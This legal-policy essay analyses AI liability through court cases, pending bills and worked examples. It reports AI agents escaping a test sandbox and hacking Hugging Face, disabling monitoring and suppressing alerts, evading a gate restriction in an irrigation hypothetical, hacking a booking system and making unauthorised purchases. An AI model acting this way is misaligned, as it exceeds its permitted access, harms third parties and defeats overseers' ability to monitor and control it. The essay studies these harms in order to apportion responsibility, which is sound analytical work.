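If the executives in the dosage example cancel the test because they would rather not know the result, they have the motive of a willfully blind person. But *Global-Tech* requires belief in a high probability, and they put the chance of a fault at 30%. They are probably reckless instead, because a 30% chance of dangerous doses is a substantial risk and saving $1 million is a poor justification for it.

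Suppose an engineer finds that the dosing tables in the training data are garbled and reports that the chatbot will almost certainly get some doses wrong. A manager is willfully blind if they believe this and cancel the test so that nobody can confirm it. The same is true of a manager who learns that only the children's tables are garbled and then tests only adult doses. That manager could later point to a good result, much as Pentalpha could point to a lawyer's opinion after hiding from him that its fryer was a copy.

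A developer that never thought about doses is at most negligent, and sometimes not even that. If a reasonable developer would have estimated a 2% chance of a fault, the expected harm would be $800,000, which is less than the price of the test. Under Learned Hand's formula, the developer could then skip the test without being negligent.

The doctrine of willful blindness therefore does little about the incentive not to test, because it applies only to developers that have already learned enough to be nearly sure of a problem. A company can avoid it by never starting to look, though warnings from outsiders can make that harder. Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state led lawsuit against OpenAI* summarises a complaint alleging that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company.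 If such warnings were specific and reached someone responsible for the product, the company could not claim ignorance just because it had run no test of its own.

### A duty to test, and protection for those who do

American product liability law already discourages some willful blindness by manufacturers. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a case about an insulation worker with asbestosis, the Fifth Circuit held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and said that they had a duty to test their products. A court applying that rule will ask what an expert would have found, even if the manufacturer never looked. The EU's AI Act imposes a more direct duty by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

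A duty to test works only if someone checks the tests. The manager who tried only adult doses would have complied with a rule that merely required "testing for dosage errors". Regulators also cannot list every danger in advance, and the developer will often be the first to suspect a new one.

The other approach is to protect companies that test. A federal law on credit discrimination is a useful model. A lender can send people of different races to apply for loans and see whether its staff treat them differently. The results are privileged, meaning opponents generally cannot use them in court, but the lender keeps the privilege only if it takes appropriate action to correct any likely violation the test reveals.

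On the figures above, protection alone would not persuade a developer to test if it is liable only for known faults. Testing and correcting would still cost it $4 million, while staying ignorant would cost nothing. A privilege that did not require correction would be worse, because a developer could spend $1 million, find the fault, leave it in place and keep the results out of court. A duty to test and a conditional privilege work better together than either does alone, because the duty gives the developer a reason to look and the privilege makes it less afraid of what it finds.

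One objection to a privilege is that it deprives victims of their best evidence, though the loss may be smaller for AI than for most products. An injured patient's expert could put the same questions to the same version of the model if the law required developers to keep old versions and courts gave access to them.

### What a warning proves

Most chatbots carry a short warning that they can make mistakes. The warning puts users on notice, but it is too general to show that a user doubted any particular answer. Likewise, it proves the developer knew that some answers would be wrong, but not that the developer knew about the one that did the harm.

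The warning becomes more damaging if the developer has more precise information. If tests show that the medical chatbot gets a third of children's doses wrong, "can make mistakes" is true but almost useless to a parent. The developer knew enough to give a useful warning and chose not to. A developer that never ran the tests cannot face that accusation, which adds to the legal risk of testing.

### *Walters v. OpenAI*

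Warnings helped the developer in *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided in May 2025. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) describes how ChatGPT came to give a false accusation against the radio host Mark Walters to Frederick Riehl, a journalist who edited a website about firearms. Riehl pasted parts of a legal complaint into ChatGPT, which summarised them accurately. He then gave it a link to the complaint, and it replied that it had no access to the internet. After two more attempts it produced a summary anyway, which said the complaint accused Walters of embezzling money from a gun rights group.

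Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She held first that the output was not defamatory, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. OpenAI had warned him repeatedly that ChatGPT can be wrong. Its replies to him had also included notices that it could not open the link and that its information ended in September 2021, which predated the complaint.

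The statement about the link was more useful than OpenAI's general warning, which applied just as much to the accurate summary of the pasted text, because it gave Riehl a specific reason to think that the second summary was invented. The ruling is convincing because Riehl had received specific warnings and had experienced ChatGPT's fabrications himself. It would be much less convincing if applied to someone who had seen only a line of small print.

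Cason also found no fault on OpenAI's part. Walters's lawyer argued, as quoted by ABA Journal, that a prudent man would not "unleash a system on the public that makes up random false statements about others". Cason replied that a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make mistakes. According to Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, she thought Walters's argument would make OpenAI liable for every error, however much care it took, which amounts to strict liability.

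Even proof of negligence would not have been enough for Walters, because as a public figure he had to prove actual malice. Cason held that this required evidence that someone at OpenAI knew the output Riehl received would probably be false. No such evidence existed. ChatGPT wrote the sentence for one user, and no employee saw it first. Actual malice is therefore nearly impossible to prove against a developer over a first, unreviewed answer, but it becomes possible to prove once somebody complains and the chatbot repeats the accusation.

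Her reasoning on negligence leaves more room for future claims by private people, who usually do not have to prove actual malice. Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable developer would have done, and did not answer OpenAI's expert, who said the company led the industry in its efforts to reduce errors. A better-prepared claimant could point to a filter that competitors use to block unsupported accusations against named people. Goldman notes that courts judge a leading company by an industry standard it largely sets itself, so a comparison with competitors may be an easy test for OpenAI to pass. Walters also admitted that he had suffered no actual losses, which would have defeated his claim anyway.

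AEI welcomes the decision because it encourages developers to warn users and reduce errors, and encourages journalists to check. But AEI goes too far in saying that journalists who depend on ChatGPT are reckless as well as negligent, since a journalist who sincerely believes the output is not reckless in American libel law. The incentive for developers is also weaker than it looks. A warning costs almost nothing, so if it were enough on its own, developers would have little legal reason to pay for expensive improvements in accuracy.

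In *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, Tedone (2026) doubts that disclaimers will remain as effective as people come to trust AI more. That is plausible, and it implies that as a chatbot improves, its rare false accusations more easily become defamatory, because it is more reasonable to take its answers as fact. Tedone also thinks that a claim like Walters's would struggle in England, because a claimant there must show serious harm to reputation and only Riehl read the chatbot's answer.

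### The Munich ruling on Google's summaries

A German court, the Regional Court Munich I, gave much less weight to the reader's ability to check. On 28 May 2026, it ordered Google to stop making false claims about two local publishers in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. The judgment (LG München I, 2026) describes searches that combined a publisher's name with the German word for a fraud scheme, which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The summary began with "Yes" and described subscription traps and frequent name changes. It had confused the publishers with unrelated companies.

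Google argued that it was only a search engine displaying other people's information. German courts hold search engines liable only after someone has told them of an obvious violation, because nobody could use the internet without them and they cannot check every page they list. The Munich court held that the summary was Google's own statement, because the AI system had chosen the wording and structure and none of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other companies. Only Google could influence the algorithms. People can also use the internet without such summaries, so the reason for protecting search engines did not apply.

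Google's lawyers also argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court accepted that this might be so, but held that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if the audience could have disproved it with more research. It compared the summary to a newspaper headline, which can be unlawful by itself because many people read no further. The summary was complete in itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check all the links.

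That last point is the strongest. A company that offers a summary to save people from reading ten pages can hardly expect them to read those pages before believing it. The argument applies to many other AI products, including those that summarise contracts or medical records. It also protects the people most harmed by a false summary. The publishers were not using the product, so they were not warned about it, and they could not make other people check.

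The ruling did not depend on what Google knew. German law allows a court to order someone to stop interfering with another's rights without proof of fault, and the publishers were seeking a preliminary injunction, not damages. The court considered whether Google's duty to check should begin only when someone complains, but did not have to decide because the publishers had complained by letter and through Google's online form. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* adds that a search on 10 February, eight days after the first complaint, still produced substantially similar claims.

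The Georgia and Munich decisions conflict less than they seem to. Riehl was one sceptical reader who had several specific warnings, while anyone who searched for the publisher could have seen Google's summary. Walters sought damages and had to prove fault. If OpenAI had kept repeating the accusation to new users after Walters complained, even an American court might have seen the case differently. The courts do disagree about who bears the risk of an unchecked answer. Cason allowed the developer to pass that risk to a well-warned user, while the Munich court left it with the company that produced the answer.

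Other German courts have reached differing decisions. Vetrugno (2026) sees courts converging on the Munich view in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, and cites rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. But Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) describes a Berlin decision that rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search results four days after the Munich ruling. The Berlin court thought that users understand such text as a summary of other people's websites. The Hamm case may reach Germany's Federal Court of Justice, and in June Google was preparing to appeal the Munich ruling, according to So's *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (2026).

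Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, supports the Munich approach because excusing companies for faulty AI would reward them for replacing human writers with it. He estimates that Google produces 16,000 erroneous summaries a second, based on an error rate of about 10% and more than five trillion searches a year. The estimate is too high because it assumes every search produces a summary, but even 160 a second would be far too many for people to check. The Munich court thought Google could at least compare a summary with the pages behind it, using automated controls if necessary. This would probably have caught the false connection between the publishers and the other companies.

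### California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models when the models escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, by the state's figures, the intrusion involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days. According to Hugging Face, the agents accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI disclosed the incident on July 21 and published a report in August.

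On November 16 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and for public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. He did not charge it with hacking, which would have raised the problem of finding a person who intended the break-in. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices.

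Foreseeability is an objective standard, but the complaint also alleges that OpenAI "knowingly" developed advanced models without necessary safeguards, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). That allegation may matter for the nuisance claim, because in 2017 a California appeals court held paint companies liable for a public nuisance for promoting lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous.

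The state tries to prove knowledge mainly from OpenAI's own records and reports. It alleges that the company acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. It also cites an October report in which OpenAI said that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, and a later report on the difficulty of supervising more capable models.

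OpenAI published both reports after the break-in, so they show what it knew in July only if the findings behind them are older. If most of the 80 incidents happened before July and involved agents getting past their restrictions, they are strong evidence that OpenAI should have expected something similar, and perhaps that it did. Incidents from August or September can be evidence that its safeguards are still inadequate, but not that it foresaw the attack.

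Willful blindness does not fit the central allegation well, because it means avoiding knowledge and OpenAI was running a test to find out what its models could do. The state's complaint is about how OpenAI ran the test and how closely it watched. Protection for companies that test should therefore cover what they learn but not the harm their testing does to others.

The allegation about disclosure affects incentives differently. Bonta argues that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive. OpenAI allegedly told investigators about over 50 more incidents than it told the public about, which would support his argument if the undisclosed incidents were serious. A developer can avoid such a gap by publishing more, but also by recording less. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *California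 sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If true, this would be evidence that OpenAI concealed information after the attack, but only weak evidence of what it expected beforehand.

The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The total penalty depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations. If it counted eighty incidents, the penalty would be $400,000. If it counted one misleading promise to each of ten million Californians, the maximum would be $50 billion.

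OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the incident OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards. According to Xinhua, OpenAI also said the incident did not affect customer data or its services.

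The point about other labs is a reasonable complaint about selective enforcement, but it does not help OpenAI much on foreseeability. If every major lab had noticed before July that agents escape their restrictions, OpenAI had more reason to expect an escape. Evidence that other labs had used similar safeguards and reasonably thought them adequate would help more. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns that jurors may treat even unexpected AI conduct as foreseeable, and advises companies to document their risk controls. Such records could show that OpenAI took the danger seriously in July, or that it overruled someone who had described the danger in advance.

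## Dividing liability between developers, deployers and users

OpenAI built and ran the models that broke into Hugging Face and also designed the test, so California did not need to divide the blame. More often, the developer, the deployer and the user are different parties, and each can point to something the others should have done. Courts have long-standing rules for dividing a loss, and lawmakers in the United States and Europe are now changing how those rules apply to AI.

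### One loss and three defendants

A developer licenses its AI model to a software company, which builds an irrigation agent with it and sells the agent to farmers. One evening a farmer tells the agent to drain a waterlogged field by morning. The permitted drain is too slow, so the agent gets around a restriction on another gate, and the water ruins $1,000,000 worth of orchids in a neighbour's greenhouses.

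The developer saw the model evade restrictions in tests and released it anyway. The deployer, a software company, let the agent open gates without anyone's approval. The user, a farmer, ignored an alert on her phone. A jury assigns 50% of the fault to the developer, 30% to the deployer and 20% to the user.

Under comparative fault, a claimant's own share of the blame reduces the damages. The neighbour did nothing wrong and can claim the full $1,000,000. If the orchids had belonged to the farmer, she could have claimed only $800,000, and many states would give her nothing if she had been mostly at fault.

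The amount each defendant owes the neighbour depends on the state. Under several liability, each pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the neighbour can collect the whole sum from any of them, most likely the developer. If the developer pays it all, it can then demand contribution from the others, $300,000 from the deployer and $200,000 from the farmer. If everyone can pay, both rules lead to the same final split.

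Several liability and joint and several liability produce different results if the deployer is insolvent. Under several liability, the neighbour collects only $700,000. Under joint and several liability, the neighbour still collects the full $1 million, and the developer and the farmer have to cover the deployer's $300,000 share. Some states divide that share in proportion to the remaining fault, 50 to 20, so the developer pays about $214,000 of it and the farmer about $86,000.

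Indemnity is a promise by one party to reimburse another. Suppose the licence makes the deployer indemnify the developer against all claims. The neighbour never signed the licence, so they can still collect from the developer, but the deployer must then reimburse the developer's $500,000.

| Situation | Developer bears | Deployer bears | Farmer bears | Neighbour bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone can pay | $500,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 | $0 |
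| Deployer insolvent, several liability | $500,000 | $0 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Deployer insolvent, joint and several liability | $714,000 | $0 | $286,000 | $0 |
| Indemnity from the deployer, everyone can pay | $0 | $800,000 | $200,000 | $0 |

An indemnity can also hurt a victim who never agreed to it. Suppose liability is several and the deployer has $400,000. It could pay the neighbour's $300,000 in full, but the indemnity means it also owes the developer $500,000. If a bankruptcy court paid both creditors the same share of what they were owed, the neighbour would get only $150,000 from the deployer.

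In *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025), a jury divided fault for a fatal crash between the driver and the maker of the automated system. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes the case as the first American verdict against a carmaker over a crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. The driver was reaching for a dropped phone when the car ran through a junction and killed Naibel Benavides. The jury assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla, which made Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation about $43 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which Florida law reserves for intentional misconduct or gross negligence, so Tesla's state of mind affected the total more than its share of the fault did.

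### Principles for setting the shares

There is no formula for dividing liability into percentages. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement on apportionment, juries consider how closely each party's conduct is connected with the harm and what kind of risk it created, including whether the party knew of the risk or was indifferent to it. A deployer that removed an approval step after repeated warnings should therefore bear a larger share than one that never thought of adding one, even if both were negligent.

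The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the loss should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose 1,000 farms use the irrigation agent, and without further precautions it causes one $1,000,000 flood a year. The agent opens a gate 50 times a year on each farm, and approving each opening takes $2 worth of the farmer's time, so approval costs $100,000 a year across all the farms. Retraining the model to respect restrictions would cost the developer $600,000 a year. If either precaution would prevent the flood, the farmers can prevent it more cheaply.

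If a newer agent adjusted the gates 5,000 times a year on each farm, approving every adjustment would cost $10 million a year, ten times the expected harm. The developer could then prevent the harm most cheaply, even though its model has the same flaw as before. This is a good reason to shift liability towards developers as agents need less supervision.

Developers' control over their models partly supports a similar shift in liability. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, argues that developers of the most powerful models have exclusive control over the models' design, training data, testing and safety mechanisms. That is largely true, but the irrigation company decided which gates the agent could open, and the farmer decided to let it run overnight.

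Users may have little control over how an agent carries out a task. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that, in Australia, a man asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and it allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. He chose the task and benefited from it, but few people would think to tell an agent not to hack anything. Training an agent not to break into booking systems takes much less effort than having every customer forbid it.

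Haykel describes a similar problem with Operator, an experimental OpenAI agent. A journalist had logged it into his online grocery account, and it spent $31.43 on eggs without his permission, even though OpenAI had built safeguards that should have made it ask first. The journalist did give it access, but it would be unfair to blame him much for relying on a safeguard that was supposed to replace his own supervision.

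Deployers have a clearer responsibility for what they let a system tell their customers. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's answers. The tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the site was less accurate than another. Air Canada could have compared the answer with its own policy far more easily than the developer could.

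Knowledge is harder to use as a basis for dividing liability as agents become more independent. The developer can learn from thousands of customers that its model evades restrictions, while each farmer sees only one farm, which supports giving the developer a larger share. But a farmer who stops looking at alerts also knows less about her own agent, and if only actual knowledge counted, ignoring them would reduce her liability. Her share should be reduced if she didn't know the model's general tendencies, but not if she didn't know something she could have learned by reading an alert.

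Profit is the least useful principle for dividing liability, because everyone in the chain profits. A farmer who replaces a night worker with an AI agent may gain more from it than the developer earns from her subscription. The developer can raise its price to cover its liability, and the deployer can bargain for a discount in return for an indemnity. A neighbour harmed by the agent cannot bargain with either of them, so compensating victims should take priority over how the companies share the cost.

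### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law applies to individuals as well as businesses, according to the website Humanoid Liability. Defendants can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, that they took ordinary care or that the plaintiff shares the fault.

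Under AB 316, the developer of the irrigation model could not defend itself in a California court by arguing that the agent acted autonomously. It could still argue that nobody could have expected the agent to get around a restriction, which is nearly the same argument. That argument fails here because the developer had seen such behaviour in its own tests, and AB 316 makes little difference to the result.

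The statute makes even less difference to claims that require intent, such as the tubing supplier's fraud claim. It stops defendants from arguing that the agent acted alone, but the claimant must still prove that a person had the required intent.

### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would let people harmed by AI systems sue under federal product liability rules. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken express promise. It would also be strictly liable if the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous when someone used or misused it in a foreseeable way. The bill has no separate claim for manufacturing defects (Drug and Device Law Blog, 2025).

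The duty to warn is objective, because it covers risks the developer knew of or reasonably should have foreseen. It does not cover risks open and obvious to an ordinary user. Developers would probably argue that everyone now knows chatbots make things up. A court should accept that argument only for the general risk of fabrication, not for a specific fault such as the medical chatbot's errors in children's doses.

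The bill is much more lenient toward deployers, who are liable as developers only if they substantially modify the system or intentionally misuse it. Carelessly or even recklessly relying on unchecked output would meet neither condition. The bill's definitions also do not match the usual roles. The irrigation company would count as a developer because it designed and coded the agent, and the farmer would count as a deployer because the term includes anyone who uses a system for their own purposes.

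Because the farmer neither modified nor intentionally misused the agent, a court would have to dismiss her from the case on request if the developer was a party and could pay. The neighbour might still sue her for ordinary negligence under state law, which the bill displaces only where the two conflict. But if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the farmer could have to bear its full liability. Her state of mind would be irrelevant, and she might pay for a flaw she could not have found. This rule makes sense for a large company that chose a foreign supplier, but it is far too harsh on an ordinary customer.

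Another provision is badly drafted. It allows a court to make a developer and a deployer "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct", but joint liability normally means paying for more than one's own portion. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the bill, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, omits the reference to a portion. If one defendant is bankrupt, whether the victim gets full compensation could depend on those words.

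The bill would also stop developers from using contracts with deployers to waive rights or unreasonably limit liability. It is unclear whether this covers the indemnity in the irrigation licence, which leaves the developer fully liable to the neighbour and only shifts the cost to the deployer afterwards. The better argument for striking down the indemnity is that it would cancel the right to reimbursement that the bill gives a deployer who pays for the developer's fault.

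### Bills on rogue agents

Hawley's other proposal, the AI Agent Accountability Act, concerns hacking. Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy introduced it after a series of break-ins by AI agents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which now requires knowledge or intent, and impose civil and criminal liability.

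Accounts differ on the state of mind required for liability. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's plan as making companies liable for recklessly designing agents and users liable for recklessly deploying them. A Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes a lower standard for developers, who would be liable if they knew or should have known that their agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. Operators would be liable only if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage.

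"Should have known" is a negligence standard. The developers of leading models can hardly deny knowing that their models can hack, so in practice these cases would depend on whether their precautions were reasonable. That test is sensible for compensation but a weak basis for imprisonment, which Murphy has said executives could face, because criminal law seldom imprisons people for risks they never noticed.

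An article in Tech Policy Press proposes a different offence, modelled on British law. A British company commits a crime if someone acting for it pays a bribe or commits certain frauds, unless the company had reasonable procedures to prevent this. An AI company would similarly be liable for failing to prevent harm by its systems. Prosecutors would have to prove the harm and its connection to the company, but not that the AI's conduct matched the definition of an existing crime. This fills the intent gap more fairly than prison terms for negligence would, because it fines the company for its own poor safeguards without treating an engineer as if they had intended a break-in.

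Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would go further on compensation. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. The orchid grower, who never agreed to the agent's terms or saw its warnings, is the kind of third party who would benefit.

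The strictest and narrowest proposal is the model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). It would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes, defined as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. It covers only general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. All developers of these models in the chain would be jointly and severally liable, and would split the cost according to their causal contributions. The bill would exempt deployers and users from this liability and void contracts that force others to indemnify a developer.

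A single flooded greenhouse would fall far below these thresholds. But the bill measures harm per event or over any 12-month period, so on a literal reading, 1,000 separate floods in one year that each did $1 million of damage would together count as a catastrophe. The orchid grower's right to strict liability might then depend on damage to 999 other farms.

The table compares the American measures.

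| Measure | Who would be liable | State of mind | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 316 | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI | Leaves existing requirements as they are | In force |
| AI LEAD Act | Developers | Negligence; none for a defective product or broken promise | Introduced in the Senate |
| AI LEAD Act | Deployers, including users | Deliberate modification or intentional misuse; none when standing in for a developer | Introduced in the Senate |
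| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers | Recklessness or negligence, depending on the account | Introduced in the Senate |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators | At least recklessness | Introduced in the Senate |
| CLAIM Act | Developers | None | Draft |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Developers of the largest models | None, but only for catastrophes | Model text |

Any bill that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Other drafts could also affect the states. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes one that would require developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports on a later Senate draft that also includes a duty of care but would override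 state AI laws, possibly including AB 316, depending on its wording.

None of these measures settles when an agent's mistake binds its user. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) raises this problem with another Senate bill, S. 5051. In the firm's example, a user asks an agent for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive booking than expected. The hotel has done nothing wrong, so either the user or a company behind the agent has to bear the extra cost.

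### Oversight and compensation in the EU

The EU deals with duties of care and with compensation in separate laws. The AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, such as those employers use in hiring. Under Article 14, the provider, usually the developer, must design the system so that the people overseeing it can do so effectively, including by interpreting its output, overriding it and stopping the system.

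Under Article 26, deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A company that punished reviewers for disagreeing with the software would break this rule even if its managers trusted every output. People who use AI for purely personal purposes do not have these duties.

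Both articles were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even once in force, they would not help most of the people in the cases above. A chatbot that drafts a lawyer's brief or an agent that buys aluminium tubing is generally not high-risk, and a breach leads to a fine rather than compensation.

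The right to compensation comes mainly from the revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market from December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for defects without proof of fault. A court can presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove.

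The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data. The orchid grower could not claim under it, because it excludes property used only for work. The bakery that paid for a new roof could not claim either, because its loss was purely financial. But a family could claim if the same water had flooded their home. If the model was a defective component of the irrigation agent, both companies would be liable to the family for the full amount, and neither could pay less by blaming the farmer.

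People with other losses must generally prove fault under national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. These included cases where a deployer had failed to monitor a high-risk system as instructed. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Breaking Article 26 may still be useful evidence of negligence, but the victim will have to prove that better oversight would have prevented the harm.

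### The case for strict liability

Many of these measures make developers pay without proof of fault, which American courts would not normally do on their own. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers under current law. Paul Ohm of Georgetown University urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, according to Roll Call.

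Strict liability would remove most of the problems that make it hard to judge blame for relying on unchecked AI output. A victim would not have to show that anyone suspected an error, and a developer could no longer save money by declining to run a test. The Future of Life Institute adds that victims cannot prove carelessness when a few companies hold the evidence.

Courts can sometimes infer fault from the event itself, as when a self-driving car runs a red light, Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios. The AI LEAD Act would allow a similar inference. This inference works less well for a wrong answer or a bad trade, because even a carefully built system will sometimes produce one.

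Hawthorne asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents pose to third parties. Suppose the irrigation companies take every precaution that is worth its cost, and their agents still flood a greenhouse every five years. Under negligence, the neighbours bear that loss, which averages $200,000 a year. Under strict liability, the companies would pay for it and could charge each of the 1,000 farms another $200 a year. If a farmer would give up her agent rather than pay that, she gains less from it than it costs other people, so it is better for her to give it up.

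Supporters of strict liability for AI often compare advanced AI to blasting and storing explosives. Courts apply strict liability to activities that remain highly dangerous despite reasonable care and that are not in common use. Ordinary use of AI is too common to qualify, but training one of the largest models might be rare enough, since few companies do it. The comparison therefore supports the Future of Life Institute's bill more convincingly than a rule that covers every AI system.

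### Over-deterrence, careless users and open models

Critics fear that too much liability will keep useful products off the market. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the AI LEAD Act and another Hawley bill would set back American AI and the economy. The usual reply is that a product that does more harm than good should leave the market. Strict liability can also remove products that do more good than harm, because the developer pays for all the harm but receives only part of the benefit. If a free medical chatbot prevents $50 million of harm a year, causes $10 million and earns its developer $5 million, strict liability would make the developer close it, even though the public would be worse off.

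A negligence rule avoids this problem if the developer takes reasonable care. Strict liability therefore seems better suited to agents that damage strangers' property than to free advice. The irrigation company can raise its price, and the orchid grower gets nothing from the agent in return for the risk.

One objection to developer liability is that users will stop checking AI output if the developer always pays. Comparative fault addresses this when the careless user is also the victim, because the user's carelessness reduces the damages. When the victim is someone else, the developer needs a right to contribution, which lets it recover part of the damages from the user. The AI LEAD Act is open to the objection about careless users because it would often dismiss careless deployers from the case. The model bill would leave ordinary negligence claims in place, so a victim could still sue a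 careless deployer, but it appears to give developers no right to contribution from that deployer.

Liability is harder to divide for open-weight models. Their developers publish the trained model for anyone to run and change, so they can't monitor its use or withdraw it, and users can remove its safeguards. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to ban such models, arguing that they strengthen defences and increase transparency. Holding developers liable for everything strangers do with an open model could have much the same effect as a ban.

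The reply is that developers choose to publish their models, knowing they cannot undo the decision. The model bill would make the developer liable for five years after release, but only for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes. This limit brings back part of the negligence test and gives developers a reason to study what a model could do before publishing it.

The AI LEAD Act excuses a developer from strict liability if a substantial modification was the sole cause of the harm. But a change counts as substantial only if the developer did not authorise or reasonably anticipate it. Developers of open models can expect some users to strip the safeguards, so the exception might rarely protect them, though they need it most. The EU's Product Liability Directive instead excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, while a company that builds a commercial product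 with it is liable for the product's defects. That protects hobbyists and universities, but it leaves a small deployer responsible for a model it did not train and may not understand.

Haykel discusses two alternatives to ordinary liability. Legislatures could grant companies immunity in return for measures such as outside audits and disclosure, or set up no-fault funds that pay victims quickly. Immunity encourages openness but leaves victims uncompensated if an audited system fails. A fund compensates them but gives companies little reason to improve unless those that cause more harm pay more into it. A fund with such charges would suit frequent losses that are smaller than the cost of a lawsuit, such as the price of eggs or an airline ticket.

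### Liability instead of new rules

Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks support the Trump administration's preference for existing liability law over new safety rules. Trump has said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand.

Stanciuc quotes Bessent telling Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Existing law, which Bessent wants to rely on, is narrower because it usually requires a victim to prove a defect or carelessness. His principle is closer to Trahan's draft than to existing law.

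Eastland also reports that few precedents show who must pay for damage caused by rogue agents or how careful developers have to be. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told her it is unsettled whether users share legal responsibility for what they instruct models to do. Courts can answer these questions case by case, but that takes years, and companies can settle the most informative cases before a ruling.

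Liability also deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. A start-up with $5 million faces the same maximum loss whether its agent does $5 million of damage or $5 billion. Mandatory insurance would help with ordinary accidents but would do little about catastrophes on the scale the model bill covers.

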